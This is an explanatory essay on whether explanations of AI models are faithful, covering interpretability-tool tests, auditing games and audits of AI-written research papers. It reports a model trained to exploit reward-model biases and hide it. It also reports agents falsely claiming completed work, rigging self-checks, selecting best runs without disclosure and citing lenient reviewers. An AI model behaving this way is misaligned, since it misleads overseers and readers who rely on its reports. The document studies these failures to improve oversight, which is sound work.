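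*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict how a "robot" (GPT-4) would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw its answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The sample was small enough that the accuracy gain could easily be due to chance.

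The result depended on how the researchers changed the question. When they replaced a word such as "all" with "some", participants were already right 82% of the time without an explanation, mostly because the answer often stayed the same. When they reversed an assumption in the question, accuracy was 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-4's explanation often did not mention the reversed assumption.

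Participants did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. For example, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one participant concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

Studies of longer answers need a different way to score predictions, because nobody can guess a whole summary word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) has readers infer what an output should contain, then checks whether the real output contains it. Explanations helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. This may be because a reader can apply a described method to a new input, while one fact reveals little about which other facts a model has learned.

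Studies with people are slow, so researchers increasingly ask language models to make the predictions. Hong and Roth found that explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, but people's by only 2. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation, perhaps by answering the question itself and assuming that the model being explained would give the same answer. A gain for a language model is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit.

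### Why Gemma gets a range wrong

Most of these tests use questions that researchers wrote or altered for the purpose. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour in ordinary use. Their automated procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. The target model answers a large number of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
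2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and looks for something unexpected. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer. The researchers keep only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the answers.
3. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
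4. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

For one prompt, Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first value, then adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 answers contained this kind of mistake.

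The agent renamed the two parameters to "a" and "b", changing nothing else, and the mistake then occurred in only 1 of 30 answers. With "upper" and "lower" it occurred in about 57%, and with "range" and "offset" in about 20%. Removing the rest of the script made little difference, so the surrounding code was not the cause. The names "max" and "min" had apparently led Gemma to answer as if the result could not exceed the first value, even though it traced the arithmetic correctly step by step. Adding a comment explaining the parameters reduced the rate only to about 73%.

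Karvonen and colleagues base their tests on the measured effects of the edits rather than on the agent's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out anything in between, which makes random variation less likely to determine the label. For example, if a behaviour occurred in 24 of 30 answers before the edit, the claim would be true if the edit reduced that to 9 and false if it reduced it to 20. An edit that reduced it to 14 would be left out of the test.

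The false claims are hard to dismiss because each describes an edit the agent chose to try. The researchers also removed claims with a vague mechanism, claims they could not reproduce, and claims about edits that changed several things at once. This reduced the test for Gemma from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

### Three tools that did not help

The researchers used these claims to test activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs with labelled features. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, and his three co-authors had worked on NLAs, so the team had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

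A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript of the prompt and Gemma's answer, then estimated the probability that a claim was true. In other runs, it could also use one of three tools up to five times. The activation oracle answered the predictor's questions about a stretch of the transcript. The NLA and the SAE each described the activations at up to 32 positions per use. The NLA produced sentences, and the SAE gave the labels of the 15 most active features.

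The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
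| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript, and Gemini did clearly worse with two of them. The tools were equally unhelpful with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out. Allowing more tool use or more positions did not help, and neither did having another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool.

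The tools did change Opus's verdict on 8% to 16% of the claims, usually from "this edit matters" to "this edit does not matter". With the NLA, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

Some of these changes were for good reasons. For example, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. Opus was judging the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stated that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, so Opus correctly concluded that the reminder would have no effect.

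In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but a judge found a statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking every position in the transcript, not just the ones Opus had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could already infer from the transcript.

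A chain of thought can also leave out what caused the answer. When the researchers ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning turned on, one prompt asked the model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. Moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom cut this to 4 of 30. Written reasoning may still help with prediction overall. The transcript-only score was 0.87 with it and 0.81 without it, although the two tests used different claims.

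### Behaviours that researchers planted

These tools have done better in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and an auditor tries to discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented research about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these supposed biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the invented research described reward models as giving such recipes higher scores.

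The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won only if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases, not if it just noticed the chocolate. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor won 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

This is an improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. NLAs mainly helped it connect a behaviour it had already noticed to reward-model bias. They did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, so an auditor using an NLA from the wrong layer could have missed the connection. NLAs also gave no benefit when the auditor could search the data from the first stage of training, because a search for "reward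 model" directly returned the invented research.

The grading may have favoured NLAs slightly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought an earlier rubric undervalued evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to give credit for it. They tuned the new rubric against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then kept it fixed for all runs.

SAEs did not reliably help in this game. In an earlier version, they helped only when the researchers trained them on data that included the invented documents. *Activation Oracles* reports success in a different game, in which a model gives hints about a secret word without saying it.

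Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because they produce something that looks out of place. An auditor looking for the secret word can list the concepts active in the model and pick out any that do not appear in the conversation. This strategy would not have worked for the randomNum mistake, because the words that caused it, "max" and "min", were in the prompt. A tool that reported that Gemma was processing these words would have added nothing unless it also showed that they caused the mistake.

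The two tests also require different skills. An auditor has to come up with a hypothesis, while the predictor in CHIVE has to decide whether a given hypothesis is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, so a defender of NLAs could say that CHIVE tests the wrong skill.

Karvonen and colleagues answered this by revisiting four published cases in which an NLA's output had suggested a cause, including the replies in Russian and the rigged calculator. They described only the behaviour to two models that predated the NLA paper, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five possible causes. For every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This weakens the claim that the NLA was needed to think of these causes. But the researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions,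 and a list of guesses is less useful than evidence for one of them. They accept that NLAs may still be useful for scanning many transcripts for something unusual.

### Reading without intervening

A stronger objection to CHIVE is that its rules exclude the methods best suited to finding causes. The predictor may read activations but may not change them or the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues made this rule because running the edited prompt would reveal the answer, and changing the activations could nearly reveal it. They acknowledge that nobody knows the highest possible score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

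Interventions can reveal influences that are hard to see in a transcript. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models descriptions of moral disputes and suggested that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of one model's verdicts from 72.3% to 62.5% and the other's from 76.2% to 72.6%. They found explicit acknowledgements of the suggestion in 113 of 500 responses from the first model and only 4 of 500 from the second.

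To find where the suggestion acted, the researchers trained a small add-on network to edit the activations of one layer. The edits were meant to make the model's next-word probabilities match those it would give with the suggestion added or removed. The researchers noted which edits mattered most, then checked this result by patching activations in the original model. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the words of the question and through filler such as spaces and punctuation, where few readers would think to look.

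They also compared two ways of training the add-on. For the first model, training the add-on to match the output probabilities recovered 47.8% of the suggestion's effect on those probabilities, while training it to match the activations recovered 20.4%. For the second model, matching activations could leave the probabilities further from the target than making no edit. NLAs also learn by matching activations, which may be one reason their descriptions omit what matters for behaviour, although Im and colleagues did not test NLAs.

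CHIVE's result therefore applies to tools that read activations, not to interpretability as a whole. The information about causes may lie in the network's weights and connections, in which case better descriptions of activations won't recover it. The activations may also contain it in a form that current tools miss. Researchers could in principle run the same test on attribution graphs, which trace connections without changing how the model runs.

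Another objection is that the test has no practical use, since anyone who can edit the prompt can rerun the model and see what changes. Karvonen and colleagues agree, but point out that auditors most need these tools for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Researchers have little reason to trust a tool on those questions if it fails on ones they can check.

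### Training a model to predict itself

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own transcripts, each followed by a claim about an edit, and trained them to answer "yes" or "no". They trained Qwen3-8B on experiments run by Claude Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on experiments it ran on itself. Each model trained on about 40,000 claims.

Both models became much better at judging claims about behaviours they had not seen in training, and their AUROC came within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 got by reading the same transcripts. They also improved on planted hints, which the training had not included. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing a user's opinion from the prompt would change its verdict. Afterwards, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was not. The larger model still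 answered "yes" too rarely, and caught only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its verdict.

This training seems to have taught the models how the target tends to behave, which any outside observer could learn, rather than how to examine their own workings. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. Belinda Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction in a planted-hint test with the same two models, so the question is still open.

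A model that explains its behaviour in its own words would be more useful because it could name a cause that nobody had thought to ask about. Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write such explanations. The larger model's accuracy at judging whether a planted hint had caused its answer rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model did not improve.

For ordinary behaviours, the researchers asked five other models to read the explanations and judge the usual claims. Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Those from the trained models helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The trained models had learned to confidently name specific edits that would supposedly change their behaviour. They were often wrong, and the stronger readers were capable enough to act on the false details.

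Explanations may work better for simpler decisions. Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026), which found that models' explanations helped to predict their behaviour. Those models classified cases from tables of data, which is closer to what the bank's model does with a loan form.

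## What does a research report leave out of the experiment it describes?

Suppose the bank's analysts retrain the loan network without postcodes and write a two-page report on the experiment for the manager. Like an explanation of a network, the report has to be much shorter than what it explains, and the manager will probably never see the rest. But its faithfulness is easier to test than that of a label or a circuit diagram, because if the analysts kept their records, someone can compare the report with what they did.

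### Tidy papers by people

In 1963 the biologist Peter Medawar gave a radio talk called "Is the scientific paper a fraud?" He was objecting to the standard order of a paper, not accusing scientists of inventing their results. Papers present the methods and results first and discuss what they mean last, which suggests that the scientist collected facts without expecting anything and then noticed a pattern. Medawar argued that scientists usually begin with a guess, and that the guess determines which experiments they run and which observations they treat as relevant. He proposed putting the discussion at the beginning.

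Even if a paper's job is only to justify its conclusion, it often matters whether the scientist made a guess before or after seeing the data, because the order affects how strong the evidence is. A guess made to fit the data cannot fail a test on those same data, as an earlier guess could, so a paper that leaves out the order makes weak evidence look strong. How the scientist got the idea doesn't matter when the evidence is equally strong either way. If a trial shows that a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, the idea could have come from a theory or a chance remark.

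Readers can find some errors without the laboratory's records. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, the degrees of freedom, and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The p-value can be calculated from the other two numbers. If a paper gives t = 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value should be about 0.036, so a paper that gives 0.01 contains a mistake. A program called statcheck recalculated roughly 250,000 p-values in this way. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that statcheck found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers, and describes such errors as mostly inadvertent.

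Statcheck tests only whether a paper agrees with itself. A psychologist who ran 20 experiments and published the one that worked would pass.

### What a short report drops

The bank's analysts would probably leave their failed runs out of the report. The manager loses nothing if they omit a run that stopped because a disk was full, since the failure had nothing to do with postcodes. But if 6 of 20 networks never learned to tell good applicants from bad ones, the analysts should report it, because an average over the other 14 would make the method look as if it works every time.

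They would also leave out many choices of analysis, such as whether to exclude applicants with missing addresses. These choices hardly matter if every reasonable option leads to the same conclusion. But three yes-or-no choices allow eight different analyses. If each analysis had a 5% chance of showing an effect that doesn't exist, and the eight were independent, there would be a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) that at least one would show it. Analyses of the same data tend to give correlated results, so the real chance would be lower, though still above 5%.

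Rejected hypotheses are mainly useful to other researchers, who could avoid testing them again. They matter to the conclusion when the analysts tested many hypotheses on the same data and reported only the one they didn't reject. For example, if the analysts compared the networks' errors in 40 occupations and found a difference only for dentists, the manager needs to know about the other 39.

The most damaging omission may be a reason to doubt the result. Suppose one analyst noticed that the bank changed its application form halfway through the study period, but the report left this out. If the new form also affected the results, the effect of removing postcodes could be much larger or smaller than the report suggests, and readers would have no way to tell from the report.

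A report can leave things out and still be honest if the analysts say how they selected what they included. For example, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", the paper that contains the Dallas diagram, discloses that its examples were chosen from the prompts where the method worked.

### The best of 20 runs

Suppose the analysts train the network without postcodes 20 times from different random starting weights and test each version on a different sample of 1,600 applicants. All 20 versions are equally good, and each would be right for 80% of applicants in the long run. Some samples happen to be easier than others, so the measured accuracy varies, with a standard deviation of

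√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,600) = 0.01,

or 1 percentage point. If the analysts report only the best of the 20 scores, it will be about 81.87% on average, which overstates the accuracy by 1.87 points. In general, for n independent scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best one exceeds the true value by an average of

σ · ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw from it falls below x. The integral is about 1.16 for 5 runs, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

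An error of this size could reverse the conclusion. Suppose the original network, which uses postcodes, is right for 81% of applicants, so removing postcodes lowers accuracy by 1 point. There is still a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 scores will be above 81%, and the best score will be 81.87% on average. The manager would read that removing postcodes made the network more accurate, even though the reported score was a real measurement.

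If the analysts wrote "best of 20 runs" and gave the standard deviation of the scores, a careful reader could correct for the selection. The analysts could also report the average of all 20 scores, which has a standard deviation of only 0.22 points, or test the winning version on new applicants, where it would score about 80%.

The best run is more informative when the runs really differ in quality. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a GPT-5-based agent that made three attempts at each of five research tasks. It improved on the method it was given in only 1 of the 15 attempts, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful attempt also beat the solution in the human researchers' paper. A report of only that attempt would correctly show that the agent can sometimes outperform experts, but readers wouldn't know how rarely it does.

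### Papers by AI agents

AI agents can now run experiments and write them up as papers without human help. They work inside a directory, so their code, logs and result files usually survive. Researchers can therefore compare an agent's paper with the underlying work in more detail than they normally can with a paper written by people.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nearly all the problems came from scientists with ties to US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents received these conditions in advance and had no time limit. They submitted a paper, code and logs, which GPT-6 Astra judged against a detailed checklist.

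Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check, which covers, for example, whether each reported number can be traced to a log. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. No submission met all of the scientists' conditions. A submission fails the integrity check if it fails a single item, but even if the pass mark were 90% of the items, only 31 submissions would pass, all from the same three agents.

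Of the 114 submissions that failed, 90 had a paper that didn't match the code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed that the agent had completed work it had not done. In one such case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the program it used to start the experiments included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. It gave this program the first program's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 out of 41 complete even though four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58.

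### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined the same submissions and found that the typical problem was a mismatch between the paper and the code, though people often describe such failures as fabrication. Submissions failed criteria on whether the paper matched the code 52% of the time, but failed criteria on hard-coded results (numbers typed into a program and presented as its output) 1% of the time. Typically, an agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 rounds when the logs showed 320, or that it had used ten random seeds when it had run nine.

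They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Among the other 211, the annotators traced 158 to the right entry in the agent's files. They found 47 only in the wrong place, such as a different experiment or a different statistic, and could not find the remaining 6 at all. The sample contained more easily traceable numbers than a typical paper. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers come from the wrong source in the agent's own files. Their examples include:

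| What the agent reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline that it was supposed to beat |
| 1.57 times as many operations | A line in a log giving the duration of one step in seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues regard this as a problem of record-keeping rather than invention, and recommend better tools. Their evidence supports this for numbers, but the 68 false claims of completed work show that a paper can also misdescribe an experiment in words. Whether an error came from record-keeping or invention also matters more to someone repairing the agent than to a reader. If the fidelity reported for the new method is really the baseline's, the reader is as badly misled as if the agent had made it up.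 Even when the files show where a number came from, you can't tell from them why the agent used it.

Misattributed numbers are hard to catch automatically. The obvious test, searching the agent's files for each number in the paper, accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers in the two labelled samples, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere. In one agent's files, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched a number in the files.

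Their stricter checker also compares words. Let C be the set of words around the number in the paper, and E the set of words attached to a matching entry in the files, such as its file name and column heading. The entry's score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|),

where |C ∩ E| counts the words that the two sets share and |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in both. If C has 9 words, E has 7 and they share 4, the score is 4/(√12 · √9), or about 0.38. The checker certifies a number only if its best entry scores at least 0.12 and the number also beats ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly different values. The decoys guard against coincidences in files full of similar entries.

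For example, one agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker matched this to 0.87487, listed in a results file under "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, and no decoy scored as high. The best match for 0.1000 was the configuration setting, with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

Across all the labelled results, the checker certified 85 numbers, and the annotators had judged 78 of them (92%) traceable. In a paper with 100 results, it would certify only about 23, perhaps two of them wrongly, and leave 77 undecided. The annotators could trace an estimated 57% of the undecided numbers in one sample and 72% in the other, so anyone who treated "not certified" as "false" would usually be wrong.

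Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same evidence that the annotators had. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. The model and the checker worked best together. On the claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

These results come from one benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the claims they both labelled. A certified number may still come from a badly designed experiment, because the checker tests only whether the number belongs to the result the paper describes.

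### A different judge

The figure of 21 out of 135 also depends on the judge. GPT-6 Astra judged every submission, including its own. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of them again with the same instructions and checklist. Opus passed 12 of the 30, while Astra had passed 6, and they disagreed about 8.

Each judge reached the same verdict on more than 90% of items when it graded a submission again. But the judges disagreed with each other, so this consistency is poor evidence that a judge is right. Opus was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The judges also ran in different software, which could account for some of the disagreement. Human experts have not settled the disagreements, so the true number of sound papers could be higher or lower than 21.

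Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight agents third. That ranking is better supported than the pass rate, though 30 submissions are too few to establish it firmly.

A judge may also look at too little of a paper. Astra's checklist had only two or three items per submission on whether numbers were traceable, and Opus 5.5's papers failed 14% of them. But the automatic checker could certify only 14% of the numbers in those papers, similar to its rate for much weaker agents. This may be because Opus 5.5 reported its headline results correctly but was less careful with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because the checker misses many traceable numbers.

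### Choosing results after seeing them

A paper's conclusion can be wrong even when every number in it is traceable, as the best-of-20 example shows. In some research systems, the software itself does this kind of selection. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two early systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task that no model could have memorised, involving sequences of coloured shapes.

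Both systems chose which experiments to report using an internal score that took test results into account, and they favoured experiments with strong test results even when the training or validation results were weak. Neither system trained on the test data, but test data are meant to show how a method performs on cases that played no part in choosing it, so test results selected this way tend to be too high. Both systems also sometimes created their own data, or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in the paper.

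A newer agent, described in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025), selects results differently. It starts from a published method and revises it until the new version scores higher, for up to 50 attempts. Many of the improvements may be real, but random variation can also produce a higher score. If the revised methods were no better than the original and each attempt had an even chance of scoring higher, the agent would need only two attempts on average to get a higher score. To judge the result, a reader needs to know the number of attempts and how the gain compares with the normal variation between runs.

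An automated reviewer gave Jr. AI Scientist's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from three earlier systems. But Miyai and colleagues warn that fabricated descriptions are difficult to detect, and that a system could learn to raise its review scores without doing better research. An invented experiment can be described as fluently as a real one, and a reviewer who sees only the paper cannot check the description against what was done.

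More recent agents have also selected results without clearly disclosing it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which agents try to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have not seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary of Owen's longer report, the agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow.

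A report can also hide what happened by including too much. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. One grader called the writing "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done". The agents also consulted several automated reviewers and cited the most lenient one in their final reports.

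### Model cards and system cards

AI companies publish reports that summarise a model instead of a single experiment. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it may fail. When Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in 2019, they recommended reporting performance separately for different groups of people. Doing so would have exposed the bank's problem with self-employed applicants. System cards are usually longer and also cover safety tests and safeguards.

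Companies vary greatly in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on the information they make public. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is partly due to changes in the questions and the companies covered, so it doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive. The index doesn't measure whether the disclosures are accurate.

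A short safety result can be true and still reassure readers too much. Suppose a developer tests 300 conversations, and the system card states only that the model never tried to deceive anyone in testing. If the model tries to deceive users in 1 conversation in 1,000, a test of this size has a 74% chance of finding no attempts. With no failures in 300 independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. For a model that holds millions of conversations a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean tens of thousands of deceptive conversations daily. Readers therefore need to know the number of trials and how closely they resembled normal use.

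For dangerous abilities, the best of several attempts may be the right result to report. A model that succeeds at a cyberattack in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Because an attacker can keep trying, reporting only the 5% average would make the model look safer than it is. The bank's analysts should report their average, but a company testing for cyberattacks should also report how often the model succeeds given repeated attempts.

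Developers sometimes publish unfavourable results, such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Outsiders can repeat some tests once they have access to the model, but usually not tests on unreleased versions or on a model's activations. For those, they have to rely on the company's summary.

### Logs that few people read

Publishing the full record of an experiment would let readers recover much of what the report omits. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether research by an AI system contained one of several flaws. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

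A larger project found the same weakness in text-only reviews. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 studies that AI agents wrote over 12 weeks in 2026. In some groups, agents commonly publicly withdrew mistaken claims and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones, so agents do not always hide failures. Their papers scored higher than human ones for rigour and for matching claims to evidence. But when evaluation relied on the text alone, agents often overstated findings of no effect and overlooked errors in the code. One laboratory's reviewers ran the code and caught flaws that text-only review had missed.

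Few people will read everything, however. In *Into the Unknown*, a typical run by one of the agents, Kimi K3, had 4,409 recorded steps. Even the automatic checker finished only 102 of the 135 submissions, mostly because some files were very large. A reader of a summarised chain of thought has a similar difficulty, but can read the original in an afternoon.

Preregistration reduces how much someone has to read to check a report. Researchers publish their hypothesis, the number of runs and the planned analysis before they see any results, so a reader can compare two short documents, the plan and the report. If the bank's analysts had promised to report the average of 20 runs, the manager would notice that they had reported the best one. Preregistration suits a test of a definite claim better than exploratory work, in which each result suggests the next experiment. It also helps only if someone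 compares the plan with what was done. Claude Fable 5, for example, had a plan, but its checking program used a different list. An agent that controls its own files could also write the plan after seeing the results, so an outside service should record the date.

Linking each number to the run that produced it would make checking faster. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers into a paper directly from the result files instead of retyping them, and expect this to prevent most misattribution. That seems optimistic, because agents in the benchmark already often inserted numbers automatically, and an automatic link can point to the wrong run. But a reader who can click on "0.9992" and see the word "baseline" will find the mistake in seconds.

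Links and logs also help readers who check only a few numbers. If 25 of the 100 results in a paper were unsupported, roughly the rate estimated from the labelled samples, a reader who checked five at random would find at least one unsupported result about 77% of the time. But checking the numbers in a paper cannot reveal the 19 runs that the author left out. For that, readers need a complete list of runs, which should come from the system that started them rather than from the agent that wrote the paper.

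## How short can a faithful explanation be?

The bank's analysts could have disclosed the other 19 runs in one sentence. But even a careful explanation of the network itself may have to leave something out, because some functions have no short description. Several researchers have tried to prove that this limits explanations of AI in general. Their central theorems are correct but rule out less than the papers' conclusions suggest.

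### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it:

K(f) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = f(x) for every input x }.

Here p is a program, |p| is its length and U is the programming language. Switching to another language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. A text that repeats "01" a million times is two million characters long, but a one-line program can print it. For a record of two million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record that can print it.

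The length of any working program is an upper limit on K, but no general method can confirm that a shorter program doesn't exist, so nobody can calculate K for an arbitrary function.

A short program can also be useless as an explanation. Suppose a network learns Go only by playing against itself. The training code, with the rules and the random seed, is a complete description of the finished network, because running it again would produce the same weights. The code might fill only a few pages, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about how the network chooses a move. The theorems in this area require only that an explanation be short for people to understand it, not that every short explanation be understandable.

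### Counting explanations

Suppose the bank's loan form has ten yes/no questions. It can be filled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a network approves or refuses each one, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of decisions. Only 2⁵⁰¹ − 1 strings have at most 500 bits (about 71 characters of plain text). Even if each string described a different set of decisions, they would cover fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁷ of the possible sets. Nearly all the others need about 1,024 bits, the length of a table that lists the decision for every completed form.

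Tolerating some errors shortens the explanation. A list of the decisions for 60% of the forms, with "refuse" as the guess for the others, would take about 614 bits and be wrong on about 20% of all forms. This contradicts the claim in Rao (2025), *The Limits of AI Explainability*, that for a random function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao's proof does support the claim for much shorter explanations, up to about 173 bits in this example.

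However, trained networks are not typical functions. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so a typical yes/no function of such pictures would need a table of about 10²³⁶ bits, and any network that fits on a disk is a rare exception. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) cites the more precise result that deep networks of moderate size can approximate functions that break down into a manageable number of steps, each depending on only a few variables. These include every function that a computer can calculate efficiently.

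A function can be exceptional in this sense and still have no description short enough to read. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) points out that a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per parameter. Reading that much at the average English speed of 238 words a minute would take about seven years without a break. Counting alone cannot show whether such a model also has a description short enough to read in an afternoon.

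### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

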